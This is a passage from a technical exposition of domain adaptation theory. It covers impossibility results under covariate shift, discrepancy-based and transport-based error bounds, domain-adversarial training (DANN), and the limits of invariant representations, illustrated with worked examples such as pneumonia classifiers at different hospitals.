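Under covariate shift with overlap, unlimited data are enough to determine the target error of every predictor. With enough source data, we can learn the probability of each label at every input that can occur in the source, and overlap means these include every target input. Averaging a predictor's expected error over target inputs then gives its target error. This may seem to conflict with the impossibility theorems.

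The published examples avoid the conflict because their source and target have no points in common, so overlap fails. Ben-David and colleagues note that the examples still work if one restores overlap by giving a tiny probability to every point that had none. The outcome then depends on whether one chooses the sample sizes or the distributions first.

Suppose the six even points share one millionth of the source probability, and the learner has 10,000 source examples. With probability 0.99, none of them is an even point, and the learner knows no more than before. It therefore fails with probability at least 0.495 under at least one of g and g′. With 10 million examples, it would almost certainly see an even point and its label, which is enough to answer correctly because all even points have the same label. But the sample size in a guarantee must be fixed in advance and be large enough for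 every pair of distributions that meets the assumptions. Ten million examples are too few for another such pair, in which the even points share one trillionth of the source probability.

So for any one source-target pair with overlap, some amount of data is enough, but no fixed amount is enough for all such pairs. A hospital has one sample of a fixed size and doesn't know which pair it faces. Limiting how rare a target input may be in the source could give a guarantee. In this example, an even point has an importance weight (its target probability divided by its source probability) of a million. Large weights also make reweighted estimates unstable.

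### The cost of samples under favourable assumptions

Ben-David and Urner (2012) showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even when the weights are bounded and the source and target are closely related. Urner's doctoral thesis, *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (2013), republishes the result with a full proof.

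Suppose there are N possible inputs and the source is uniform over all of them. Half the inputs are labeled 1 and the other half 0. The target is uniform over one of these halves, so its labels are either all 1 or all 0, and the learner doesn't know which. The hypothesis class H contains only "always 0" and "always 1", and the learner has to pick the right one.

This adaptation problem looks about as easy as possible. Covariate shift and overlap both hold, and every importance weight is at most 2. The divergence is 0 because the two predictors in H disagree everywhere. One of them has no target error, and a single labelled target example would be enough to identify it.

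Without such an assumption, the learner needs an input that appears in both its labelled source sample and its unlabelled target sample, because otherwise nothing connects the source labels to the target inputs. If there are N equally likely inputs, a given source example and a given target input match with probability 1/N, so the expected number of matches between samples of sizes n and m is nm/N. As in the birthday paradox, a match becomes likely only when the samples reach about the square root of N.

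In the thesis version, when ε + δ is at most 1/4, no learner can guarantee target error ε with probability 1 − δ if

n + m < √(ln 2 · N) − 1

That is about 830 samples for a million possible inputs, and about 3 × 10^38 for black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. Redko and colleagues quote the 2012 theorem with √((1 − 2(ε + δ))·N), which has a different constant but grows at the same rate with N.

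The result agrees with the bound on target error. Every predictor in H has a source error of 1/2, so λ is 1/2, and the bound is 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1. The missing assumption is again that some predictor in H does well in both domains.

The result is also consistent with the positive results for importance weighting, though less obviously. A learner given the weights would know which inputs belong to the target, and would need only a few labelled source examples from that half. Urner points out that the positive results assume the weights are known, and that the huge samples are needed to estimate them.

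If labels vary smoothly, a learner can infer something about inputs near a labelled example, but this helps mainly in low dimensions. The thesis also considers labelling functions that change by at most L per unit of distance on a d-dimensional cube. Points spaced 1/L apart can still have arbitrary labels, and a grid with that spacing has (L + 1)^d points. This number replaces N, and it grows quickly with d. With L = 9 and d = 20, the learner needs more than eight billion samples.

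However, most of the samples can be unlabelled. Ben-David and Urner analyse an algorithm that discards every source example in a region where no target input has appeared, then trains on the rest. When H contains a predictor with no target error and the weights are bounded, the algorithm needs only about as many labelled source examples as in ordinary learning theory. It still needs more unlabelled target examples than there are possible inputs.

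Unlabelled target data can be necessary. Redko and colleagues describe an example with three points in a row, labelled 1, 0 and 1. The source is uniform over all three, while the target is uniform over the middle point and one of the outer points. The learner has to return a linear classifier, which can't label all three correctly. The learner can learn every label from source data alone and still not know which outer point to get wrong, so its error is at least 1/2 on one of the two possible targets. With a few unlabelled target inputs, it can tell which outer point is in the target.

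### Does it matter if nobody chooses the shift to be difficult?

An obvious objection is that real-world labellings are not chosen to make a particular learning algorithm fail. Hospitals differ because of their scanners, patients and record-keeping, and many classifiers do transfer. Ben-David and colleagues agree that domain adaptation clearly works in practice.

The theorems show that every learner fails on some problem that meets the stated assumptions, so no proof from those assumptions alone can guarantee transfer. They do not show that such problems are common, or that a particular classifier will fail at a particular hospital. When a classifier does transfer, the problem must have satisfied some condition beyond covariate shift and a small divergence.

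*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that the existence of some hard problems does not make domain adaptation hopeless in general. Its main theorem shows that problems that are efficiently learnable without shift remain tractable under bounded covariate shift. The basic reason is that if no importance weight exceeds W, any predictor's target error is at most W times its source error. With W = 2, for example, a source error of 1% guarantees a target error of at most 2%. In Ben-David and Urner's problem, both predictors have a source error of 1/2, so the same inequality guarantees nothing. The 2018 result therefore needs a class that can fit the source almost perfectly. The paper also warns that learning under shift could require orders of magnitude more data.

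Another response is to assume that problems come from some probability distribution and consider the average error instead of the worst case. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) does this by treating the source, the target and the labelling rule as drawn together. In the example with twelve points, suppose that rule g′, under which even points have the same label as odd ones, is true with probability 0.99. "Always 0" then has an average target error of 1%. If g and g′ are equally likely, no learner can have an average target error below 50%. This approach can give useful guarantees, but they depend on the probabilities, which are an assumption about the shift. The learner cannot check them against its data, because the data look the same under both rules.

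The examples are hard because source and target inputs never coincide, which is normal for rich data even without an adversary. Two hospitals will practically never produce the same X-ray pixel for pixel. Ben-David and colleagues observe that when no input appears in both samples, any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. The assumption that identical X-rays have identical chances of pneumonia then places no constraint on the data. Practitioners who expect a classifier to transfer make a stronger assumption, that X-rays which look alike in the relevant respects have similar labels at both hospitals.

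Ben-David and colleagues wanted assumptions that an expert in the application can judge, that can be stated precisely in mathematics, and that are strong enough to prove a guarantee. They thought very few of the assumptions in use met all three requirements. A radiologist could reasonably say whether two hospitals would read the same film in the same way, but this assumption, covariate shift, is too weak to prove a guarantee. A small λ combined with a small divergence is strong enough, but a radiologist has little basis for saying whether some setting of a network's weights would work well at both hospitals.

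## Does a divergence fitted to the loss give a tighter bound?

The HΔH-divergence compares how often two predictors disagree in each domain, which suits problems where all errors count equally. It does not suit estimating lung volume from a chest X-ray, because two programs will give slightly different numbers for practically every film. They therefore disagree about 100% of the time at any hospital, and the divergence is near 0 however much the films differ between hospitals. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replace the frequency of disagreement with an average loss.

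Let e_S(h, h′) now be the average loss between the answers of h and h′ on source inputs, and e_T(h, h′) the same average on target inputs. The discrepancy distance is

disc(S, T) = max over h, h′ in H of |e_S(h, h′) − e_T(h, h′)|

Under the 0-1 loss, the discrepancy is half the HΔH-divergence. A learner can estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled inputs. For losses of the form |y − y′|^q that never exceed 1, the true discrepancy exceeds this estimate by at most a multiple of the Rademacher complexity of H plus a confidence margin. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, that margin is about 0.09.

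### The bound and its constants

Let h_S be the predictor in H with the lowest source error and h_T the one with the lowest target error. For any loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, Mansour and colleagues prove that every h in H satisfies

e_T(h) ≤ e_T(h_T) + e_S(h, h_S) + disc(S, T) + e_S(h_S, h_T)

The proof again has three steps.

1. By the triangle inequality, e_T(h) ≤ e_T(h_T) + e_T(h, h_T).
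2. By the definition of the discrepancy, e_T(h, h_T) ≤ e_S(h, h_T) + disc(S, T).
3. By the triangle inequality, e_S(h, h_T) ≤ e_S(h, h_S) + e_S(h_S, h_T).

The published proof applies the triangle inequality through h_S first, so the last term of its bound is e_T(h_S, h_T) instead of e_S(h_S, h_T). Both versions are correct. The second term is 0 when the learner minimises source error exactly, but the first and last terms depend on target labels, as λ does in the HΔH bound.

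If one predictor is best in both domains, the last term vanishes and the new bound is never looser than the HΔH bound. The gain is largest with noisy labels. In the earlier threshold example with 10% label noise, the HΔH bound for the best threshold was 0.5. The new bound includes the noise only once and gives 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.3. The true target error is 0.1.

Mansour and colleagues also claim that the older bound can be three times as large as the new one. Their example is a class with a single predictor, whose discrepancy is 0 because a predictor has no loss against itself. The new bound then equals the target error, while the older one equals the target error plus twice the source error. They write that the older bound exceeds three times the target error when the source error is at most the target error, but it does so only when the source error is larger, and the factor is exactly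 3 when the two are equal. With a source error of 5% and a target error of 20%, the older bound is 30%, only 1.5 times the target error.

The new bound can also be looser than the HΔH bound. Suppose the label switches at 0.5 in the source and at 0.7 in the target, and 20% of source inputs and 5% of target inputs lie between those points. For the threshold 0.5, the HΔH bound adds λ = 0.05 to the discrepancy, while the new bound as stated adds 0.2. The version in the published proof adds 0.05 because it measures the disagreement on target inputs.

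### Which differences affect the loss

Suppose source inputs are −1 and 1 with equal probability, and target inputs are uniform on [−√3, √3]. The set {−1, 1} has probability 1 in the source and 0 in the target, so the total variation distance d_1 is 2, its maximum. Now take predictors of the form wx with a slope w between −1 and 1, and squared loss. The average loss between two of them is

(w − w′)² · E[x²]

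The average of x² is 1 under both distributions, so the discrepancy is 0. If labels follow the same line through the origin in both domains, every predictor has the same error on the source and the target. The total variation bound would guarantee nothing here.

With several input variables, the same argument uses the matrix of second moments, whose entries are the average products of each pair of variables. For weight vectors of length at most 1, the discrepancy is four times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between the source and target matrices.

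The value depends on the class and on the loss, as the same two distributions show:

| Predictors | Loss | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 above a threshold, else 0 | 0–1 | 0.58 |
| wx, with w in [−1, 1] | Absolute | 0.27 |
| wx, with w in [−1, 1] | Squared | 0 |
| wx + cx², with w and c in [−1, 1] | Squared | 3.2 |

The losses have different scales, so the sizes of the values can't be compared across rows, but only one row is 0. Adding a curved term to the predictors introduces the average of x⁴, which is 1 in the source and 1.8 in the target.

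However, a discrepancy of 0 does not guarantee a low target error. Suppose the label is x³ in both domains and slopes range from −2 to 2. The source inputs are −1 and 1, where x³ equals x, so the slope 1 has no source error, but its mean squared error on the target is 1.26. The best slope for the target is 1.8, which has an error of 0.62.

The HΔH-style bound also fails in this example. The joint error λ is 0.94, attained at slope 1.4, so the bound for slope 1 would be 0 + 0 + 0.94, which is below the true error of 1.26. The proofs do not cover squared loss because it violates the triangle inequality. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. The bound of Mansour and colleagues also fails for squared loss. At slope 0 it gives 2.26, but the true error is 3.86. Both bounds hold in this example with root-mean-square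 errors, which satisfy the triangle inequality.

For squared loss, Mansour and colleagues offer a different guarantee. It applies to algorithms that minimise the training loss plus a penalty of r times the squared norm of the predictor. Imagine running such an algorithm once on the labelled source sample and once on the target sample with its true labels. If the target labelling rule belongs to H and agrees with the labels in the source sample, the losses of the two resulting predictors differ at every input by at most

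κσ · √(disc / r)

Here disc is the discrepancy between the two samples, κ limits the size of the inputs, and σ limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction. If κσ = 1 and r = 0.01, the difference can be as large as 0.2 when the discrepancy is 0.0004. Halving that limit requires reducing the discrepancy to a quarter of its value.

A more general version drops both assumptions about the labels and adds δ′, the root-mean-square error of h_T on the source sample plus its root-mean-square error on the target sample. Even when the discrepancy is 0, the bound is 4κ²Mδ′/r, where M limits the size of predictions and labels. Since δ′ depends on target labels, it has the same role as λ.

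### Fewer candidate labelling rules

The discrepancy is a maximum over all pairs in H, including pairs unrelated to the task. Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, argue that this makes it too conservative to guide training. They pick a smaller set H″ of predictors that could plausibly be close to the target labelling rule. For each h, they compute the smallest and largest loss h would have on the target inputs if some member of H″ were the true rule, and they assign h the midpoint. The generalized discrepancy is the largest gap, over all h and all members of H″, between the loss assigned to h and its loss against that member.

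In one example, slopes range from −1 to 1, the source inputs are −1 and 1, and x² averages 2 over the target inputs. Reweighting the source inputs leaves the ordinary discrepancy at 4, because x² is 1 at both of them. If the target slope is known to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the target loss of the slope −1 lies between 3.92 and 5.12. Assigning it the midpoint, 4.52, leaves a gap of at most 0.6. Every other slope has a smaller gap, so the generalized discrepancy is 0.6.

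The midpoint is computed without the source labels, so they matter only through the choice of H″. If H″ contains nothing close to the target rule, a small generalized discrepancy guarantees little, and this problem cannot be detected from unlabelled inputs. Cortes and colleagues prove that a one-parameter family contains a suitable H″. They also analyse the case with a few labelled target examples, which they think may be the most realistic.

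With labels from both domains, one can use the labels themselves in place of h′. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) uses a discrepancy of this kind, which in its simplest form is

max over h in H of [e_T(h) − e_S(h)]

Adding this divergence to the source error bounds the target error by definition, without λ or a triangle inequality. The bound is tight in the paper's sense, because some predictor in H comes arbitrarily close to it. But it need not be tight for the predictor a learner picks. In the x³ example, the maximum is 6.06, at slope −2, so the bound for slope 1 is 6.06, while the target error at slope 1 is 1.26.

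### A discrepancy for the predictor in use

Once training has produced a predictor h, the bound has to cover only that h. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, therefore hold h fixed and take the maximum over h′ alone:

d_h(S, T) = max over h′ in H of (Pr_T[h′(x) ≠ h(x)] − Pr_S[h′(x) ≠ h(x)])

This divergence also omits the absolute value, because the proof of the HΔH bound requires only a limit on how much disagreement can increase from source to target. The new bound is e_S(h) + d_h(S, T) + λ.

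Using d_h instead of the HΔH-divergence can make the bound much tighter. If we swap the source and target hospitals in the earlier example of two pneumonia predictors, one based on lung opacity and one on a scanner mark, the predictors always disagree at the source and never at the target, so half the HΔH-divergence is still 1. But d_h is 0 for both predictors, because disagreement only falls from source to target. If opacity determines the label everywhere, the bound for the opacity predictor drops from 1 to 0, which is its true error. The gain is much smaller in the earlier threshold example, where the bound falls from 0.6 to 0.5 for the threshold 0.1 and does not change for 0.5, 0.6 and 1.2.

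Zhang and colleagues also replace the 0–1 loss, because classifiers in practice output a score for each class. The margin at an input is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, divided by two. The margin loss is 1 if the margin is negative, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to a chosen level γ, and stays 0 above it. Margin disparity is the margin loss of f′ when f's predictions are used as the labels. The margin disparity discrepancy is the largest increase in margin disparity from source to target, over all f′.

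Margin loss is not symmetric, so the discrepancy distance theorem does not apply to it. Zhang and colleagues still prove a bound, in which λ is the smallest sum of source and target margin losses. Where f labels an input correctly, the disparity of f′ is the margin loss of f′ on the true label. Where f is wrong, its margin loss is 1, which is at least as large as any disparity there.

A larger γ shrinks the sampling terms, which are proportional to 1/γ, but makes the source margin loss harder to reduce. With k classes, one of these terms is 2k²/γ times the Rademacher complexity of the scores. For 31 classes and γ = 1, the multiplier is 1,922. If the complexity were 1/√n, this term alone would stay above 1 until the source sample reached about 3.7 million examples. Computing λ still requires target labels.

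### f-divergences

Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*, build a discrepancy from f-divergences. These average a function φ of the density ratio between source and target, and include total variation, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and Pearson's χ². A standard formula turns each one into a maximum over test functions, and Acuna and colleagues allow only test functions of the form ℓ(h(x), h′(x)), the loss between h and some h′ in H. This gives

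max over h′ in H of |E_S[ℓ(h, h′)] − E_T[φ*(ℓ(h, h′))]|

where φ* is a function computed from φ. For total variation φ*(t) = t, and with the 0–1 loss the maximum over both predictors is half the HΔH-divergence. The gain is that the theory now covers divergences that training algorithms minimise in practice. The bound has the same form as before, source error plus discrepancy plus joint error, so the part that needs target labels has not changed.

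The absolute value can make the discrepancy larger than the corresponding f-divergence, which contradicts a lemma in the paper. For χ², φ*(t) = t²/4 + t, so φ*(1) = 1.25. If source and target are identical and H contains a predictor that disagrees with h everywhere, the discrepancy is at least |1 − 1.25| = 0.25, although the χ² divergence is 0. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* points out that the absolute value can overestimate the divergence and that Acuna and colleagues drop it from their training algorithm. Without the absolute value, however, the quantity limits how much disagreement can fall from source to target, while a bound on target error has to limit how much it can rise. The 2024 paper starts from a sharper version of the formula and defines a new discrepancy, f-DD, to close this gap between theory and algorithm.

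### Distances that do not depend on H

Other bounds use general-purpose distances. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that source inputs must move to turn the source distribution into the target. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between a function's average on the source and its average on the target, over a ball of smooth functions defined by a similarity function called a kernel.

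For the inputs at ±1 and the uniform distribution on [−√3, √3], the Wasserstein distance is 0.44. MMD with the kernel (x·x′)² is 0, because that kernel compares only the averages of x². A kernel sensitive to the whole shape of a distribution would give a positive value, so the choice of kernel also determines which differences MMD measures.

The Wasserstein distance has a practical advantage over the discrepancy, because any pairing of source inputs with target inputs gives an upper limit on the distance between the two samples, whereas a trained h′ gives only a lower limit on the discrepancy. The Wasserstein distance also stays small when two distributions are close together but don't overlap, as in the ninth-decimal example. However, the predictors must be smooth, which rules out thresholds.

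However, in d dimensions, the distance between samples overestimates the true distance by an amount that shrinks only as N^(−1/d) with sample size N. At d = 70, halving the excess takes about 10^21 times as many samples. These bounds also depend on λ. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) compares one earlier bound based on MMD and four based on moving inputs in this way, and all five contain a joint-error term.

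### Separate terms for inputs and labels

Chen and Xia remove λ by measuring covariate shift and concept shift separately. Their starting point is the bound of Zhao and colleagues, whose label term compares the source and target labelling rules at the same input. Where an input can occur in only one domain, the other domain's rule has no defined value, so neither does the comparison. Chen and Xia instead compare labels at different inputs. They find the cheapest way to move source inputs onto target inputs, with an entropy term of weight β that makes the solution unique, and then compare the labels of each source input and the target input it moves to. Their bound is

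e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + K_x · (cost of moving the inputs) + K_y · (average distance between paired labels)

K_x limits how fast the loss can change with the input, and K_y limits how fast it can change with the label. The bound covers regression, noisy labels and domains that don't overlap.

In the twelve-point example from the impossibility theorems, the source points are odd and have label 0, and the target points are even. The classifier "always 0" has K_x = 0 because its output is constant. The bound is 1 if the even points have label 1, since every source-target pair then has different labels, and 0 if they have label 0. In both cases it equals the true target error, but computing it requires target labels.

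The label term can also be positive when the labelling rule has not changed. In the twelve-point example, no input has different labels in the two domains, yet the term is 1 in the first case. Similarly, if y = x in both domains, with source inputs at ±1 and target inputs uniform on [−√3, √3], the predictor h(x) = x predicts every label exactly. With absolute loss and β close to 0, the input and label terms are each 0.44, so the bound is 0.89. The discrepancy bound for slopes in [−1, 1] is 0.27.

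Chen and Xia estimate the input term by subtracting the distance between two halves of the same sample, which corrects most of the sampling excess. For the label term, they average the distances between the observed labels in each pair. Label noise inflates this estimate. If a random 10% of binary labels are flipped in both domains and nothing else differs, the estimate tends to about 0.18 instead of 0. The convergence theorem for the input term assumes β = 0 and the one for the label term assumes β > 0, so no single β satisfies both assumptions.

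Chen and Xia then compared the estimated bound with measured test error, using β = 0.2. In the first test, a small network predicted the melting behaviour of mutated enzymes from 20 features. The source was the 60 enzyme families with the smallest pretraining error, and each of the other 120 families was a target. Most estimated bounds were slightly above the test error. In two image tasks, they computed the bound at regular checkpoints during training, and it rose and fell with the test error. But on PACS, a set of photographs and drawings of objects, the bound was much too high. In a synthetic task with known labelling rules, their bound was tighter than that of Zhao and colleagues when the shift was large.

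Computing the estimates requires target labels, which would also give the test error directly, so the estimates are useful mainly for diagnosis. Chen and Xia attribute the failures on new enzyme families to a large concept shift, but their label term would also be large if the same rule applied to all families and its values changed quickly between the paired enzymes.

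## Does making source and target data look alike to the model reduce target error?

A neural network turns each input into features before predicting a label. Source and target inputs may differ greatly but have similar features, so one can try to shrink the divergence by changing the features. An invariant representation is a set of features with the same distribution in both domains. In Ben-David and colleagues' 2006 tagging experiment, the best representation had both a small divergence and a low training loss, and many later methods train a network to achieve both.

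Let g be the map from inputs to features, and let H now contain predictors that take features as input. The HΔH bound applies to the features without any change:

e_T(h∘g) ≤ e_S(h∘g) + ½ d_HΔH(S_g, T_g) + λ_g

h∘g means computing the features with g and then applying h. S_g and T_g are the source and target distributions of those features. The last term, λ_g, is the joint error of the best predictor in H that uses these features. A learner can lower the first two terms by choosing g and h. Its choice of g also changes λ_g, but the learner can't measure that change without target labels.

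### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a training method, usually called DANN. It trains a feature extractor g, a label predictor and a domain classifier together. The domain classifier receives the features and guesses whether they came from a source or a target input. The joint objective is

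E = L_label(S) − α · [L_domain(S) + L_domain(T)]

L_label(S) is the average label loss on the labelled source examples. The other two terms are the domain classifier's average losses on source and target inputs, weighted by α. Training chooses the domain classifier's weights to maximise E, which makes that classifier's loss small. It chooses the weights of the feature extractor and the label predictor to minimise E, which favours features that predict the source labels but do not reveal the domain.

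Ordinary training software can train a model to make source and target features more alike with one extra component, a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. The same update that improves the domain classifier therefore changes the features to make the domains harder to separate.

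The label loss is a surrogate for the bound's source error. The domain loss is a surrogate for the divergence, because the proxy A-distance falls to 0 as the domain classifier's error rises to ½. E has no surrogate for λ_g.

The domain classifier is also an imperfect substitute for the divergence. Ganin and colleagues rely on the 2006 bound, which uses d_H and fails for some hypothesis classes. They ask for a domain classifier at least as flexible as the label predictor, but the proof of the corrected bound requires one that can detect every disagreement between any two label predictors. Even if one trained domain classifier does no better than chance, a better one might still tell source from target data.

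The method nevertheless improved accuracy on several image tasks. The table gives the share of target images that Ganin and colleagues classified correctly.

| Source → target | No adaptation | DANN | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) → digits blended with photos (MNIST-M) | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic numbers → house numbers (SVHN) | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
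| House numbers → handwritten digits | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic traffic signs → real ones | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

DANN did not improve accuracy when adapting from handwritten digits to house numbers, where the network reached 25% without adaptation. Across twelve transfers between types of Amazon review, its mean accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 76.1% for the same network without the domain classifier.

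The review experiments also show that target error can fall while the divergence rises. Features from a denoising autoencoder, a model that learns to restore corrupted inputs, raised the ordinary network's mean accuracy to 80.3% but had a larger proxy A-distance than the raw data. This doesn't contradict the bound, which is only an upper limit, but lower divergence doesn't always mean better features.

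### An alignment that reverses the labels

Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which perfect alignment makes a solvable problem unsolvable. Source inputs are uniform on (−1, 0) and have label 1 above −½. Target inputs are uniform on (1, 2) and have label 1 below 3/2. The predictor that outputs 1 between −½ and 3/2 classifies every input in both domains correctly, so λ is 0 for the class of intervals.

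Now let the feature map add 1 to every input up to 0 and subtract 1 from every input above 0. Source and target features are both uniform on (0, 1), so no domain classifier can tell them apart. But the source label is 1 when the feature is above ½, and the target label is 1 when it is below ½. Whatever a predictor answers at a given feature value, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Therefore, for every h,

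e_S(h∘g) + e_T(h∘g) = 1

and λ_g is 1. A predictor with no source error gets every target input wrong.

Another feature map aligns the domains equally well and causes no harm. The feature |x − ½|, which folds the line at ½, makes both distributions uniform on (½, 3/2), and in both domains the points whose feature is below 1 have label 1.

| | Original inputs | Shifted features | Folded features |
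|---|---|---|---|
| ½ divergence | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| λ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bound when source error is 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Target error when source error is 0 | between 0 and ½ | 1 | 0 |

The shift moves the whole bound from the divergence, which the learner can estimate, to λ, which it can't. DANN's objective has the same value for the shifted and folded features. If the target labels were reversed, the shift would give a perfect predictor and the fold one that is always wrong, yet the learner would have the same data. The impossibility theorems rest on the same ambiguity, and adding a feature extractor does not remove it.

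Alignment also creates concept shift. Covariate shift holds on the original inputs because one rule labels both domains. But the shifted map sends −0.3, which has label 1, and 1.7, which has label 0, to the same feature value, 0.7, so the probability of a label given the feature now depends on the domain.

The upper bound of Zhao and colleagues, introduced earlier for raw inputs, shows this when applied to features. Its last term then compares f_S and f_T, the probabilities of label 1 given each feature value in the source and target domains. For the shifted features, the source error and the divergence can both be 0, but the last term is 1. So small source error and invariant features are enough only if the labelling rules also agree after the transformation. Zhao and colleagues say that on the original inputs their last term is ½, while λ is 1 for predictors that output 0 on one interval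 and 1 elsewhere. But the predictor that outputs 0 only between −1 and −½ has no source error and a target error of ½, so λ is at most ½ and their bound has no advantage there.

### Features that discard information

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. Their main example has the same structure as the earlier one, in which lung opacity and a scanner mark always agree at the source hospital and never at the target. A feature extractor that keeps only one of the two features gives matching distributions and no source error, whichever one it keeps. If opacity determines the label, the target error is 1 when the extractor keeps the scanner mark and 0 when it keeps the opacity.

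Once training has fixed a feature map, the network can only use predictors that depend on those features, which are a subset of all the predictors it could have learned. Choosing features therefore means choosing a smaller hypothesis class H, which cannot raise the divergence between source and target or lower the joint error.

An invertible feature map, from which the input can be recovered exactly, doesn't create concept shift. If p(y|x) is the same in both domains, then so is the probability of a label given the feature. But an invertible map also leaves the total variation distance between the domains unchanged, so making two different distributions identical always requires discarding some information.

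Johansson and colleagues therefore add an explicit term to their bound for the cost of this loss. The bound has three parts:

1. The source error, reweighted towards feature values that are common in the target, wherever the source density of the features is at least some threshold ε.
2. The extra probability that the target puts on features that are rare in the source, multiplied by the largest possible loss.
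3. The excess target information loss, η. It is the average over target features of the loss under target labels minus the loss under source labels.

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the first two parts are 0 for a predictor that fits the source, and η is 1. It is 0 when the feature map is invertible or when the discarded information matters equally in both domains. Measuring η, like measuring λ, requires target labels. Johansson and colleagues suggest keeping η small by adding a reconstruction loss, which penalises features from which a network can't rebuild the input. However, they only conjecture that less invertible features make η larger. A reconstruction loss may also preserve much background unrelated to the label.

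### Label frequencies set a floor on the error

If pneumonia is much more common at one hospital than at the other, invariant features force errors. The predictions depend only on the features, so a predictor with matching features must flag the same share of films at both hospitals. Zhao and colleagues express this with the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which with base-2 logarithms runs from 0 to 1. Let S_Y and T_Y be the source and target distributions of the labels. If d_JS(S_Y, T_Y) is at least d_JS(S_g, T_g), then for every h,

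e_S(h∘g) + e_T(h∘g) ≥ ½ · [ d_JS(S_Y, T_Y) − d_JS(S_g, T_g) ]²

The proof has three steps.

1. Applying h to the features can't increase the distance between domains, so the two distributions of predicted labels are at most d_JS(S_g, T_g) apart.
2. Within each domain, the distance between true and predicted label distributions is at most the square root of the error.
3. By the triangle inequality, d_JS(S_Y, T_Y) ≤ √e_S + d_JS(S_g, T_g) + √e_T. Rearranging and squaring gives the result, because (√e_S + √e_T)² is at most 2(e_S + e_T).

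Pneumonia frequency is 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label distributions is 0.163. With perfectly invariant features, the source and target errors therefore sum to at least 0.08.

A more direct argument gives a much larger lower bound. With perfectly invariant features, the predictor flags the same share of films at both hospitals, and its error at each hospital is at least the gap between that share and the true frequency. The two errors therefore sum to at least 0.342 − 0.012 = 0.33. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) prove this for zero source error in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, showing that the target error is then at least the difference in label frequencies. A predictor that was perfect at Mount Sinai would flag 34.2% of NIH films, so at least 33% of its answers there would be wrong.

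Alignment can fail even when the two domains have equal label frequencies. In Zhao and colleagues' example, half the inputs in each domain have label 1, so both lower bounds are 0, yet the source and target errors sum to 1.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect in three sets of digit images with different label frequencies, MNIST (60,000 training images), USPS (7,291) and SVHN (73,257). They reduced every image to 16 by 16 greyscale pixels and trained DANN with the same small network on four source–target pairs. In each case, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than 10 iterations and then gradually fell, while source training accuracy kept rising. They report similar curves for artificially unbalanced data.

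The decline in target accuracy fits the theory but is weak evidence that alignment was the cause. Ganin and colleagues also saw target accuracy decline slightly late in training on photographs of office objects, and it declined far more when they switched off the domain classifier.

Experiments that vary the label frequencies are more convincing. Wu and colleagues generated source data with equal numbers of two classes and target data with 10% of one and 90% of the other. A model with perfect alignment and no source error could reach at most 60% target accuracy. DANN reached 59.1%, while the same network without adaptation reached 89.4%. When the target classes were balanced, DANN scored above 99%.

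Johansson and colleagues used MNIST as the source and removed digit classes from the target one at a time. When the target images also came from MNIST, DANN became steadily worse as they removed classes, although a network trained on the source alone should have done well. When the target was MNIST-M, DANN helped for small changes in the label frequencies, but as the changes grew it eventually did no better than source-only training.

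They then kept DANN's features and refitted only the label predictor, using target labels. The refitted predictor did almost as well as a network trained entirely on target labels, so the features still contained the information needed to predict target labels. This does not show that λ_g was small. In Zhao and colleagues' example, λ_g is 1, but one could still refit a perfect target predictor on the shifted features.

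### Aligning features within each class

One remedy is to align the features of source and target examples that have the same label. In Zhao and colleagues' example, this would rule out the shifted features, because they put label 1 in opposite halves of the interval in the two domains. It would also remove the minimum error imposed by differing label frequencies, because aligning within each label allows those frequencies to differ.

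Because the target examples have no labels, many methods use the network's own predictions instead. *IDAL* (2025), for instance, gives the domain classifier the label predictor's output along with the features. This can fail without warning. On the shifted features, a predictor that fits the source data assigns the target labels exactly backwards, yet the target classes it predicts match the source classes perfectly. Wu and colleagues similarly point out that an earlier method, which used predictions to reweight classes, worked only if the classifier was already good.

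Another approach uses labels from several source domains to find features whose distribution within each class is the same in all of them. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) analyses these methods and compares them with methods that align the overall feature distribution. Class-wise alignment works if the within-class distributions are also the same in the target. The paper stresses that this is generally hard to show, because a feature can be stable across every source domain and still change in the target.

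### Correcting the label frequencies

If the features have the same distribution within each class in both domains, one can weight the source classes so that their frequencies match the target's, and align the features after that. The target frequencies are unknown, but one can estimate them from how often a source classifier flags target inputs. At the threshold used earlier, the Mount Sinai network flagged 95% of films with pneumonia and 57% of those without. If these rates also held at NIH and a share r of its films showed pneumonia, the network would flag a share q of them:

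q = 0.95·r + 0.57·(1 − r), so r = (q − 0.57) / 0.38

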